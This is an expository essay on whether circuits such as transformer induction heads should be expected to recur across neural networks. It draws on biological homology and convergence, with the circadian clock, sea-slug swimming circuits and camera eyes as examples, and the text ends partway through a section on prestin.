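# Homology and convergence as reasons to expect the same circuits in different neural networks

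## Circuits, induction heads and two kinds of biological similarity

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the parts of a trained neural network to explain how it computes its outputs. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on its weights, numbers that usually start out random and that training adjusts step by step to improve the outputs. Large language models have billions of weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers have to find those mechanisms by examining the trained network.

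Finding a circuit (a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation) is slow work, so researchers usually find one in a few networks and then expect it in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies this expectation. For example, if a circuit turns up in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which other models probably have it? Trott thinks the field has no coherent theory that would answer these questions.

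Biologists make the same kind of inference when they study a mechanism in a mouse and apply the result to another animal. If two species share a trait because both inherited it from a common ancestor, the similarity is called homology, and it is a good reason to expect shared machinery as well. If the trait arose separately in each lineage, the similarity is called convergence, and on the usual view it supports only a similarity of function. Two animals may both fly, for example, but use different mechanisms to do so. Separately trained networks have no common ancestor in any obvious sense, yet researchers keep reporting that they share machinery. It is therefore unclear whether homology, convergence or neither justifies expecting the next network to contain the same circuit.

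### Tokens, layers, heads and circuits

Most of the evidence about language models concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly all their competitors. A transformer language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at each position the residual stream, and treat it as a communication channel through which later layers can read whatever earlier layers added.

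A layer has two parts. One of them, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each position on its own. The other part moves information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads that run side by side. At every position a head computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at the current position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of the values to the current position:

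$$A_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad \text{output}_i=W_O\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a matrix of learned weights. A head "attends" to a position when $A_{ij}$ is large there. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, and the values determine what information it takes.

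*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of a network whose nodes are neurons or directions (combinations of neurons) and whose edges are the weights between them. Later papers also allow larger components as nodes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a node may be a whole attention module or a whole MLP. The choice of nodes matters because the same head can do several unrelated jobs, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that heads, neurons and layers may not be the natural units of a network. Two researchers could disagree about whether two models share a circuit simply because they divided the networks differently.

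### The induction circuit, step by step

The standard example of a circuit in a language model is the one that continues a repeated sequence. Given the text A B C A B, it predicts C as the next token because C followed B last time. Elhage and colleagues worked out how transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs make this prediction.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
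| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Mark added by the earlier head | none | A | B | C | A |

A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position. Position 3 then encodes both its own token, C, and the previous token, B. The induction head is in the second layer. At position 5, its query encodes the current token, B, and its keys encode each position's previous token. Only position 3 has B as its previous token, so the head attends there. The value at position 3 encodes that position's own token, C, so the head's output raises the probability of C as the next token.

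The shift is what makes this work. A head that simply matched the current B against earlier tokens would attend to position 2 and find another B, which is no help in predicting what comes next. Because the keys come from the tokens one place back, the match lands on the successor. Leaving out details, the score that the induction head gives to position $j$ when the model is at position $i$ has the form

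$$\text{score}(i,j)\approx x_i^{\top}\,W\,x_{j-1}$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for the token at position $i$ and $W$ is a matrix that yields a high number when the two tokens are the same. A model with a single layer cannot do it. All heads in a layer read the same input, so the marks would not yet be there to match against.

The circuit does not store a table of which words tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where the ordinary statistics of language don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this test to define an induction head as any head that attends and copies in this way on repeated random sequences. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses the term "prefix matching"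 for locating the earlier occurrence of the current token and "copying" for promoting the token that followed it.

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour because they wanted to compare 34 transformers of different sizes, and the mechanism is much harder to read off the weights in large models with MLPs. They also argued that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text to go on. They graded their evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models but only correlational in large ones.

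Under this definition, a head can pass the test without containing the mechanism in the table above. Elhage and colleagues briefly mention that a model can use a second algorithm for induction if it keeps explicit information about positions in its residual stream. They also found two-layer models with a head that attends somewhat further back than the previous token, presumably so that the match can cover a longer stretch. So "this model has induction heads" may be a claim about what some heads do or about how they do it, an ambiguity familiar to biologists.

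### Universality

Before anyone had described induction heads, Olah and colleagues stated the general expectation as their universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature is a direction in the network's activations that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve in an image. In image classifiers, they found curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture across four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They also found a couple of these low-level features in models trained on Places365 photographs instead of ImageNet.

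They called this evidence anecdotal and said that better evidence would require characterizing several features properly, finding those same features in many models, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Correlated activity is not enough, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector would fire on many of the same images even though they detect different things.

How researchers should study neural networks depends on how far universality holds. If it holds in the strongest sense, Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers fill in once and consult for every model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of models of particular importance to society, study each from scratch, "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allow for intermediate cases. A more recent review, *Mechanistic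 Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), goes further and treats universality as a fundamental premise of the field, without which efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed. The 2020 position of Olah and colleagues seems sounder, because a circuit in one network is just as easy to find whether or not other networks share it. Without universality, researchers could not assume that the finding applies to other networks.

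Researchers have since split the hypothesis into several versions. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the claim that models converge on the same algorithms or recurring computational patterns, from strong universality, the claim that their internal representations approach a common form. They find the weak version reasonably well supported. Support for the strong version comes mostly from numerical measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process program code, argues that the literature mostly treats universality as a yes-or-no question, even though the answer differs between its aspects.

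In Trott's list of such aspects, two models' circuits may agree in function (some component does the same job), position (at a similar depth in the stack), development (the component appears at a similar point in training), relations to other components, or configuration (the region of weight space they occupy). Induction heads agree across models in every aspect except configuration. Their agreement in relations is less informative than it looks, though. Trott says that induction heads share their relation to a previous-token head by definition, but this is true only if the definition mentions the mechanism. Under Olsson and colleagues' behavioural test, the relation has to be checked in each model.

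Trott also ran a small test on the simpler half of the circuit, heads that attend to the preceding token, in Pythia, a suite of openly available language models. The test covered four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size. The seed sets a network's initial weights and often the order of its training data. In all four sizes, these heads tended to emerge at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their position in the network varied considerably more than their timing. Trott measured only attention patterns, so the results don't show what else these heads do.

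### Which animals are the comparison?

Writers on universality soon turn to biology for comparisons, but they don't all use the same part of it. *Zoom In* describes an imaginary world in which every species has a completely unrelated anatomy, and raises the question of whether anyone there would seriously study more than humans and a couple of domestic animals. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah again compares recurring circuits to the similar anatomies of animals, which he attributes to evolution. But real animals have similar anatomies largely because of common descent. A dog's skeleton is a guide to a horse's because both animals inherited theirs from the same ancestors.

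Olah (2021), in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, instead compares universality to convergent evolution. Dolphins and bats evolved echolocation independently, and in the same way an optimization process (evolution or gradient descent) produces the same result several times. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error.

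Olah himself saw a weakness in the analogy with convergence. The popular examples of convergent evolution concern capabilities, like flight, whereas universality concerns the internals of networks. The recurrence of a feature would be more like two organisms independently coming to use the same chemical. The recurrence of a circuit is even more specific, and Olah compares it to the same mutation arising several times independently. He stresses that the note is rough and that he is a layman in biology, but this caveat is the most useful part of it, because convergence in its textbook form gives little reason to expect networks to converge on the same circuits.

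*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) uses the same biology but reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares language models with about a billion parameters and reports that different model families produce the same capability through different mechanisms. It likens this to vision, which it describes as relying on different proteins of different origins in vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods. In fact, the light-sensitive proteins in all three groups, the opsins, descend from a common ancestral protein, although the eyes evolved separately. Convergence has therefore been cited as a parallel for both shared and different circuits, so the term needs a clear definition.

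### Homology, convergence, parallelism, analogy

According to *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons*, Richard Owen introduced the term "homologue" in 1843 for "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". Owen had an ideal body plan in mind, but after Darwin, **homology** came to mean similarity between two organisms because both inherited the trait from a common ancestor. Homologous traits, such as the human arm and the whale's flipper, need not look alike or do the same thing. *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates* rejects similarity of form or function as a criterion altogether, using the noses of elephants and whales as an example. Biologists also rely on homology when they generalize a mechanism from one species to another, a practice that the philosopher William Bechtel has analysed as the assumption of conserved mechanisms.

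**Convergence** is similarity that arose independently in separate lineages, as with the echolocation of bats and dolphins. **Parallelism** is similarity that also arose independently, but from the same inherited developmental resources. For example, marine threespine sticklebacks colonized many northern lakes, and in several of them their descendants separately lost their pelvic spines through changes in the regulation of the same gene, *Pitx1*. These populations had all inherited the gene and the developmental pathway in which the changes occurred.

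Biologists do not agree on where parallelism stops and convergence begins. According to *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, parallelism first meant similarity between close relatives and convergence meant similarity between distant ones, but the distinction has been disputed ever since. *Quantifying the extent of morphological homoplasy*, a study of fruit flies, notes that some authors distinguish the two by whether similar or different genes changed, while others go by how alike the ancestral forms were, regardless of the genes. ("Homoplasy" is Ray Lankester's 1870 term for all similarity that common ancestry does not explain.) For circuits, the interesting question is how similar the underlying mechanisms are, which *Repeated evolution of similar phenotypes* treats as fundamental to both concepts. The outward trait alone cannot answer this, because different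 genetic routes can lead to the same trait.

Two structures are **analogous** if they have the same function but no common origin, whether or not they work by the same mechanism. The wings of flies and birds are analogous because both keep the animal in the air, but a bird's wing is a modified forelimb and a fly's is an outgrowth of the body wall. A behavioural test for induction heads, taken alone, shows little more than that the heads have the same function.

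### What networks could have in common

To find counterparts among networks, we can start by listing what distinguishes one network from another. Trott defines a model instance as $m_{A,\theta,D}$, a system with architecture $A$, initial parameters $\theta$ and training data $D$. We can add the training procedure, which includes the optimizer and the number of steps. Two networks might contain the same circuit because they share something in any of these categories, and it is useful to distinguish four possible reasons.

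*Weight inheritance*, in which one network starts from the trained weights of another, comes closest to homology. It happens in fine-tuning, when a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data. The copy starts with any induction heads the original had, though further training may damage them.

*Shared design* refers to the architecture, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and training corpus that two networks have in common when they do not share trained weights. For example, two networks can be the same Pythia model trained from different random seeds. Neither inherits anything the other learned, but both have attention heads, whose built-in query-key matching is most of what an induction head needs. This case is closer to the stickleback lakes than to the arm and the flipper.

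*Task demand* means whatever the data and the training objective reward, regardless of the mechanism that supplies it. Written text often repeats names and phrases, so a model that can continue a repetition makes fewer errors. This gives us reason to expect that the next model will contain something that does the job of an induction head, but not that it will use the previous-token mechanism rather than the second algorithm that Elhage and colleagues mention, if both do the job equally well.

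*Optimization pressure*, the tendency of training to reach some workable solutions rather than others, could be a reason to expect the same circuits in different networks. For instance, small improvements may lead to one solution but not to others. From task demand alone, we should expect analogous circuits. Olah's repeated mutation also requires either a strong bias in where training ends up or a design that leaves few ways to solve the problem.

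Shared design and task demand are awkward to tell apart in language models, because the training data belong to both. The quantity that training reduces is the average error in predicting each token of the corpus $D$ from the tokens before it:

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The training corpus $D$, which Trott's definition treats as an ingredient of the model, also defines the task here. An experimenter who changes the seed, the size or even the architecture but keeps the same corpus therefore keeps the same task. If the circuit recurs, the shared corpus and the shared task demand explain it equally well. This applies to Trott's comparison, since all the Pythia seeds were trained on the same data.

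Only experiments that change the training data can distinguish dependence on a particular corpus from dependence on task demand, and the kind of change matters. Replacing one corpus with another that shares no text but has just as much repetition tests whether the particular corpus was needed. Removing the repetitions while keeping the text as similar as possible tests whether the demand was needed. The Places365 models that Olah and colleagues examined are comparable to the first experiment, because they were trained on different photographs that were as full of edges and curves as those in ImageNet. Curve detectors still formed, which counts against dependence on one particular dataset but doesn't test whether task demand was needed.

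## How common descent supports generalization in biology

When biologists find a mechanism in one species and expect it in another because the two are related, their reasoning has roughly this form:

1. Species S has mechanism M.
2. S and T share an ancestor.
3. That ancestor had M.
4. Lineages seldom lose M.
5. Therefore T probably has M.

Laboratory work can show that species S has mechanism M, and S shares an ancestor with species T because all animals share one. It is harder to show that this ancestor already had M, since M could have arisen in S's line after it split from T's. It is also hard to estimate how readily lineages lose or replace such a mechanism.

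T should have M because its ancestors did. This argument doesn't depend on what M does for the animal, so it holds even if another mechanism would serve T just as well.

### A toy calculation

Suppose that lineages lose M at a constant rate $r$ per million years, and that the ancestor lived $t$ million years ago. The probability that T's line still has M is then

$$P(\text{T has M}\mid\text{ancestor had M})=e^{-rt}$$

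The loss rates below are invented for illustration, and the dates are rounded.

| Loss rate $r$ | $t=90$ (roughly mouse and human) | $t=600$ (roughly fruit fly and mouse) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99% | 94% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 55% |
| 0.005 | 64% | 5% |

How well findings in one species generalize to another depends on how often lineages lose inherited traits. If loss is rare, findings in flies are a good guide even to mice, but if it is common, findings in mice are a doubtful guide to humans, although the two are much more closely related.

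The formula takes for granted that the ancestor had M. If we have only examined S, we also need to consider how easily a lineage can acquire M by itself. Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone looks at S, that the ancestor had M, let $s=e^{-rt}$, and let $g$ be the probability that a line starting without M ends up with it. If the two lines evolve independently,

$$P(\text{T has M}\mid\text{S has M})=\frac{p\,s^2+(1-p)\,g^2}{p\,s+(1-p)\,g}$$

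A discovery in one species is most informative about its relatives when the mechanism is unlikely to arise twice. For example, with $p=0.5$ and $s=0.914$ (the middle row for mouse and human), if M is hard to acquire ($g=0.01$), finding it in S raises the probability that T has it from 46% to 90%. If M is easy to acquire ($g=0.3$), the probability rises only from 61% to 76%.

Real rates of gene loss vary. *Convergent latitudinal erosion of circadian systems in a rapidly diversifying order*, a study of 96 species of perch-like fishes, found that several lineages had separately lost genes for the daily clock. The losses were common in polar and deep-sea habitats and increased with latitude. Predictions about a polar fish based on a laboratory species therefore have to account for the polar fish's habitat as well as how closely the two species are related.

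Casein kinase 1, an enzyme that helps to set the speed of the clock, is at the other extreme. Spangler, Jonnalagadda and colleagues report in *A wrinkle in timers* (2025) that its active site is identical in mammals, fruit flies and the nematode worm *C. elegans*. The site has probably stayed the same because the enzyme also takes part in cell division, cell death and other processes, so a mutation that suited the clock could still kill the animal.

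### The clocks of flies and mice

The circadian clock is also the best-documented example of biologists reasoning from common descent. It keeps a rhythm of about 24 hours inside an organism, even without light or other outside cues. *Generalization and Discovery by Assuming Conserved Mechanisms* (Bechtel, 2009) traces how researchers explained this clock in the fruit fly *Drosophila* and then extended the explanation to mammals.

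Fruit flies emerge from the pupa around dawn, and they keep to that time even in total darkness. In 1971 Konopka and Benzer produced mutant flies whose rhythm was too short, too long or absent. All three mutations lay in one gene, which they named *period*, or *per*. (Names of genes are in italics and names of their proteins in capitals.)

To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA and then builds the protein from the copy. In 1990 Hardin, Hall and Rosbash found that *per* RNA and PER protein both rise and fall every day, with the protein about eight hours behind. They proposed a feedback loop. PER accumulates, enters the cell nucleus and stops the cell from making more. The existing protein then breaks down, the gene becomes active again, and the cycle repeats.

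Fly researchers still did not know what delayed PER's entry into the nucleus, or how PER could switch off a gene when it had no site that binds to DNA. In 1994, another search for mutants turned up the gene *timeless*, or *tim*, which explained the delay. PER and TIM pair up in the outer part of the cell, and neither enters the nucleus without the other. But TIM cannot bind to DNA either, so the researchers suspected that PER interferes with some unknown protein that normally activates *per*.

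Researchers first found that protein in mice, through a gene called *Clock* whose mutation lengthened the daily rhythm and could abolish it. When they cloned the gene in 1997, they predicted that its protein binds to DNA and suggested that it might be the mammalian counterpart of the activator that had not yet been found in flies. Researchers soon identified a partner protein, BMAL1, and showed that the pair could also bind to the control sequence of the fly's *per* gene. Fly researchers then looked for *Clock* in *Drosophila* and found it in 1998, along with evidence for a counterpart of *Bmal1*, now known as *cycle*.

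Meanwhile, other groups had found *per* in mice and humans. The mouse protein was about 44% identical to the fly's, and mammals have three versions of the gene. By then, the fly's clock seemed to be a good model of the mammalian one.

Cryptochrome, or CRY, was harder to generalize from flies to mammals. Daylight resets the fly's clock through CRY, which senses the light and triggers the breakdown of TIM. Researchers at first assumed that the two CRY proteins in mammals had the same function. Mouse retinas contain them, and mice without CRY2 failed to adjust to light. But these mice also had a longer daily rhythm in total darkness, where losing a light sensor should make no difference. According to Bechtel, the researchers who observed this tried to explain it away.

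Mice lacking both CRY proteins had no rhythm in constant darkness. In cultured cells, both human CRYs blocked the activity of CLOCK and BMAL1. So in mammals, CRY represses transcription (the copying of genes into RNA) as PER's partner, the role TIM plays in the fly.

The clue to what resets the mammalian clock came from frogs, whose pigment cells contain a light-sensitive protein called melanopsin. Researchers later found melanopsin in the inner retina of mammals, in the nerve cells that carry light signals to the brain's clock. Mice without melanopsin adjusted their clocks to light less well, and mice that also lacked working rods and cones did not adjust them at all.

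| Job in the clock | Fruit fly | Mammal |
|---|---|---|
| Activate *per* | CLOCK and CYCLE | CLOCK and BMAL1 |
| Repress *per* | PER with TIM | PER with CRY |
| Reset the clock by light | CRY | Melanopsin, with rods and cones |

Bechtel mainly argues that the assumption of conservation was useful even where it turned out to be false. If a familiar part does an unfamiliar job, researchers know to look for whatever now does its old job, and to ask what happened to the part it replaced. The search for melanopsin's role began this way, and without the fly as a model, researchers would have been much less sure what was missing.

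This is a good reason to assume conservation in a laboratory, where a wrong assumption leads to another experiment, but a weaker reason to rely on it in a species that nobody will examine. A biologist who had assumed that mice have the same clock as flies would have been right about PER, CLOCK and BMAL1 but wrong about PER's partner and the light sensor.

### What became of mammalian TIM

Mammals also have a gene that resembles the fly's *tim*. In 2003, Barnes and colleagues suppressed it in slices of rodent brain and found that the daily rhythm disappeared. They took this as evidence that mammals had kept every part of the fly's clock, but Bechtel still described the gene's role as undecided in 2009.

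It now seems clear that researchers were comparing the wrong genes. Early in animal evolution, an ancestral gene duplicated, and the two copies, *timeless* and *timeout*, diverged. Biologists call genes orthologs if they diverged when one species split into two, and paralogs if they diverged after a duplication. Fruit flies have both copies, but mammals have only *timeout*, which is officially named *Timeless*. The name probably dates from before anyone had distinguished the two copies, according to *Light Entrained Rhythmic Gene Expression in the Sea Anemone Nematostella vectensis*.

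Bullo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Coevolution of Drosophila-type timeless with partner clock proteins*, searched for both types of the timeless gene across the animal kingdom. They found the fly type in most of the large group that includes insects and molluscs, and also in sea urchins, but not in vertebrates. Sea urchins are more closely related to vertebrates than flies are, so the ancestors of vertebrates must have had the gene and lost it. Nematodes, flatworms, scorpions, termites, some crustaceans and the group containing bees and ants lost it independently.

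The best-established function of mammalian TIM is to protect DNA while the cell copies it, as part of a complex described in *The TIMELESS effort for timely DNA replication and protection* (Patel and Kim, 2023). This function is unrelated to the time of day, but TIM may also influence the clock. Engelen, Janssens and colleagues (2013) reduced the amount of TIM in cultured mouse and human cells and found that the daily rhythm became about an hour shorter (*Mammalian TIMELESS Is Involved in Period Determination and DNA Damage-Dependent Phase Advancing*).

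Evidence from whole animals is mixed. In *TIMELESS mutation alters phase responsiveness and causes advanced sleep phase*, Kurien, Hsu and colleagues (2019) found a mutation in a small family whose members slept and woke unusually early. Mice with the equivalent mutation slept and woke about half an hour early and responded differently to pulses of light, but the length of their daily cycle was normal.

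*The impact of Mendelian sleep and circadian genetic variants in a population* found no evidence that carriers of reported *TIMELESS* mutations sleep earlier. It also found that a *PER3* variant was associated with a shift of only about seven minutes, compared with the 4.2 hours reported in earlier research. Studies of families identified by their unusual sleep probably exaggerate the effects of such mutations. Mammalian TIM may fine-tune the clock, but the evidence no longer supports assuming that it has the same function as TIM in flies.

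The comparison of CRY proteins has a similar problem. Butterflies and moths have two types, one sensitive to light and the other a repressor. *The Circadian Clock in Lepidoptera* describes the hypothesis that early insects had both, and that *Drosophila* later lost the repressor while bees and beetles lost the light sensor. Bullo and colleagues note that vertebrates lost the fly type. If this is right, flies and mammals kept different members of the same family, and CRY did not take over TIM's role in the lineage leading to mammals, contrary to what Bechtel's account suggests.

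Spangler and colleagues point out that the fly's CYCLE has also lost a region that mammalian CRY covers on BMAL1 to repress the clock genes. This loss is probably why the fly's CRY is not a repressor.

### How biologists establish homology

These mistakes show how important it is to match the right parts. Shared function is a poor guide, since circadian clocks evolved independently in bacteria, plants, fungi and animals. Anatomists had to match parts long before they could read genes, and in 1952 the zoologist Adolf Remane set out the classic criteria for doing so.

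One criterion for homology is a structure's position in the body, including which parts it connects to. In reptiles, the quadrate and articular bones form the jaw joint. Mammals have a different jaw joint, but in their embryos two middle ear bones, the incus and the malleus, form in the corresponding place and meet in the same way. Fossils of intermediate animals, some with both jaw joints, confirm the match. The two pairs of bones are homologous even though one hinges the jaw and the other transmits sound.

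Detailed resemblance is also evidence of common descent. Two unrelated proteins match at roughly one position in twenty by chance, so the 44% match between fly and mouse PER needs an explanation other than chance. The evidence is strongest when function does not require the resemblance. Two swimming animals may both have streamlined bodies because that shape moves easily through water, but many of the matching details in two related proteins could have differed without harm.

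The trait also has to fit the family tree. Birds and bats both have wings, but most of the animals between them on the tree do not, so if both had inherited wings from a common ancestor, many other lineages would have had to lose them. Their forelimbs do fit a single origin. Bird and bat wings are therefore homologous as forelimbs but not as wings, and a claim of homology has to specify the level of description. Biologists build the tree mainly from other evidence, such as the rest of the genome, to avoid circular reasoning.

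Colin Patterson added a further test in 1982. If two structures occur together in one animal, they cannot be the same structure. Fruit flies have both *timeless* and *timeout*, so the single mammalian gene cannot be the direct counterpart of both.

### When homologous traits work differently

Even when a protein is correctly matched across species, it may not be part of the same mechanism. *C. elegans* has counterparts of PER and casein kinase 1, but Spangler and colleagues report no clear counterparts of CLOCK, BMAL1 or CRY, so it would be wrong to infer from PER that the worm has the complete animal clock. The worm uses its counterparts of PER and casein kinase 1 to time its moults, among other things.

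In this example the function changed as well, but mechanisms can also change while the trait stays the same. In *developmental system drift*, a term True and Haag introduced in 2001, two species inherit the same trait from an ancestor, but the genes and developmental processes that produce it diverge. For example, the vulva is homologous in the nematodes *C. elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus* and forms from corresponding cells. In *C. elegans*, a signal of the epidermal growth factor type causes these cells to form the vulva, while in *P. pacificus* a different family of signals, called Wnt, does this.

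Drift is possible because natural selection acts on the result. If two signals can each produce an organ, a mutation that disables one of them does little harm, and the species may come to depend on the other. The insect clock is an example of how such a change could begin. Bullo and colleagues note that the fly type of TIM is not essential for the daily rhythm in linden bugs, crickets, firebrats and cockroaches, although these insects still have it. Such a lineage could lose the gene and still keep a working clock.

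Sakurai, Katz and colleagues found the same kind of divergence in working nervous systems. The sea slugs *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris* both swim by bending their bodies left and right. In *Melibe*, two pairs of neurons, Si1 and Si2, belong to the circuit that generates the rhythm. The neurons on each side inhibit those on the other, so the two sides fire alternately.

In 2011 the researchers identified the homologous neurons in *Dendronotus*. Si2 had a similar role there, but Si1 was not part of the circuit that generates the rhythm and did not inhibit the neurons on the opposite side. The two animals swim in nearly the same way, but their homologous neurons form different circuits.

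In 2017, Sakurai and Katz used a drug to block synapses (connections between neurons) in *Dendronotus*, which stopped the swimming rhythm. They then used a computer to give the neurons artificial connections arranged as in *Melibe*, and the rhythm returned. Evidently the same neurons can produce the same behaviour with either wiring, so the behaviour does not require a lineage to keep the wiring it inherited.

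Circuits can also differ between closely related mammals. The Transmitter's *Systems and circuit neuroscience need an evolutionary perspective* describes two species of deer mice. A midbrain circuit controls escape from threats in the species that lives among dense vegetation, but not in the species that lives on open dunes, which tends to freeze. This difference is less surprising than the sea slug case, because the mice also behave differently.

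In the toy calculation, the swimming behaviour, the neurons that produce it and the connections between those neurons can each have their own loss rate. Common descent may therefore be strong evidence that a relative has the same neurons but weak evidence that those neurons have the same connections.

### Steel's circle

Related species may differ in the detail that matters, so researchers who want to apply a result from a model organism to a target species need to know that the two are alike in the relevant respects. If they could learn this only by working out the whole mechanism in the target, they would have no need for the model. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

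Steel's answer is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the model organism, stage by stage. They then use what they know about the two species and their relatives to identify the stages where the model and the target are most likely to differ, and compare only those. The model saves more work when there are fewer stages to compare.

One example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from moulds that grow on grain and nuts. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice, so researchers needed to know which animal was the better guide to humans. In all three species, liver enzymes turn the poison into a reactive compound that can damage DNA. The important difference is how well other enzymes neutralize this compound. Mice neutralize it very efficiently, while humans are more like rats. Researchers can establish this from human tissue, without exposing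 anyone to the poison.

Steel also observes that early differences in a process affect the outcome only if they lead to later differences. It can therefore be enough to compare a late stage through which all the earlier effects must pass. This fails if the target has a route to the outcome that bypasses that stage.

Steel's method avoids circular reasoning only if researchers can tell in advance where differences are likely. Howick and colleagues objected in 2013 that knowledge of mechanisms is often too incomplete for this, and the history of research on the circadian clock supports their objection. In the mid-1990s, few biologists would have expected CRY to have different roles in flies and mice. They discovered the difference because a mutant mouse behaved unexpectedly in the dark. Steel can fairly reply that extrapolation was never meant to provide certainty, and that each comparison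 between species improves the list of stages to check. Extrapolating to another mammal is now much safer than extrapolating to the mouse was.

Checking only a late stage can also miss differences in mechanism. It works well for aflatoxin because the question is whether people will get cancer. In the sea slugs, it would not reveal the difference between the circuits, since the signals that reach the muscles alternate between left and right in both species. The behavioural test for induction heads has the same weakness, because two networks could pass it using different circuits.

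## How much mechanism convergent evolution carries

When no common ancestor had a trait, biologists cannot use common descent to predict which other species will have it, but they can still reason from the problems that animals face. Currie's *Comparative Thinking in Biology* calls this a convergent inference. If several lineages have separately evolved a trait that suits a certain environment, another lineage in that environment has probably evolved it too. Biologists can also infer the environment from the trait. A palaeontologist who finds flippers on an unknown reptile can infer that it lived in water, because dolphins and penguins have flippers and swim.

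Unlike the argument from common descent, the argument from convergence depends on what the trait does for the animal. Natural selection has to push separate lineages towards the same solution, and it cannot act on differences in mechanism that don't affect survival or reproduction. On the common view, convergence therefore produces only similar functions. Currie quotes the philosopher Paul Griffiths, who considers it a truism that similarities due to shared function are shallow: "The deeper you dig the more things diverge."

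Some lineages also cannot reach a solution that would suit them. Cats kill by clamping their jaws around their prey's throat, and a gap between their front teeth and molars leaves room for the windpipe. Marsupial predators evolved dog-like skulls at least four times, but no known marsupial evolved a cat-like one. One explanation is that marsupial molars all emerge from a single point in the jaw, which may limit the shapes the teeth can take. Another is that newborn marsupials need a strong jaw to climb to the pouch.

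Animals with closely matching forms may still use them differently. Sabre-toothed skulls evolved in several unrelated groups. Massive Science's *Sabre-toothed carnivores killed many types of prey in many ways* describes an analysis of jaw shape and bite force that found evidence against researchers' earlier assumption that all these animals hunted in a similar way.

Convergence is still useful evidence. Currie (2013), in *Convergence as Evidence*, argues that it is central to confirming hypotheses about adaptation. An explanation of why cats have a gap in their teeth is merely plausible when cats are the only case, but it becomes testable when other lineages face the same problem. *The Role of Analogy in Adaptive Explanation* concedes that evolutionary history often constrains selection too much for biologists to simply project from one lineage to another. It recommends comparing close relatives,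 whose development differs less, or combining the comparison with many other cases and other kinds of evidence.

### Camera eyes

The usual example of shallow similarity is the camera eye, in which a single lens focuses an image on the retina. Both vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses and squid have camera eyes. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had no complex eyes.

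| Feature | Vertebrates | Cephalopods |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the retina in the embryo | Outgrowth of the brain | Infolding of the skin |
| Light-sensitive ends of the receptor cells | Point away from the light | Point towards the light |
| Nerve fibres | Cross the front of the retina and leave through a blind spot | Leave from behind, with no blind spot |
| Response of a receptor cell to light | Its voltage becomes more negative | Its voltage becomes less negative |

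A biologist who knew only the octopus eye would correctly predict that a vertebrate eye has a lens in front of a retina, but would be wrong about the wiring of the retina and the chemistry of its cells. Optics requires a lens at the right distance from the receptors but does not determine which way the receptors face.

The two kinds of eye do share more than a function, however. Fish and squid both have round lenses that bend light most strongly at the centre and less towards the edge, which prevents the blur that a uniform ball of glass would produce. Optics explains this similarity of mechanism, but the similarity doesn't extend to the material. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, point out that evolution has used a variety of proteins to make lenses transparent. So the eyes share a mechanism where physics leaves few alternatives and differ elsewhere,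 which is a weaker claim than Griffiths's truism.

### Prestin

Separate lineages sometimes converge even in their molecules. Echolocating bats and toothed whales, such as dolphins, find prey by listening for the echoes of their own calls, which requires hearing very high frequencies. In the mammalian ear, outer hair cells amplify sound by rapidly changing length. The protein prestin drives this motion by converting changes in voltage directly into movement. According to *From the ultrasonic to the infrared*, experiments on mice without prestin suggest that prestin makes hearing about 100 times as sensitive.

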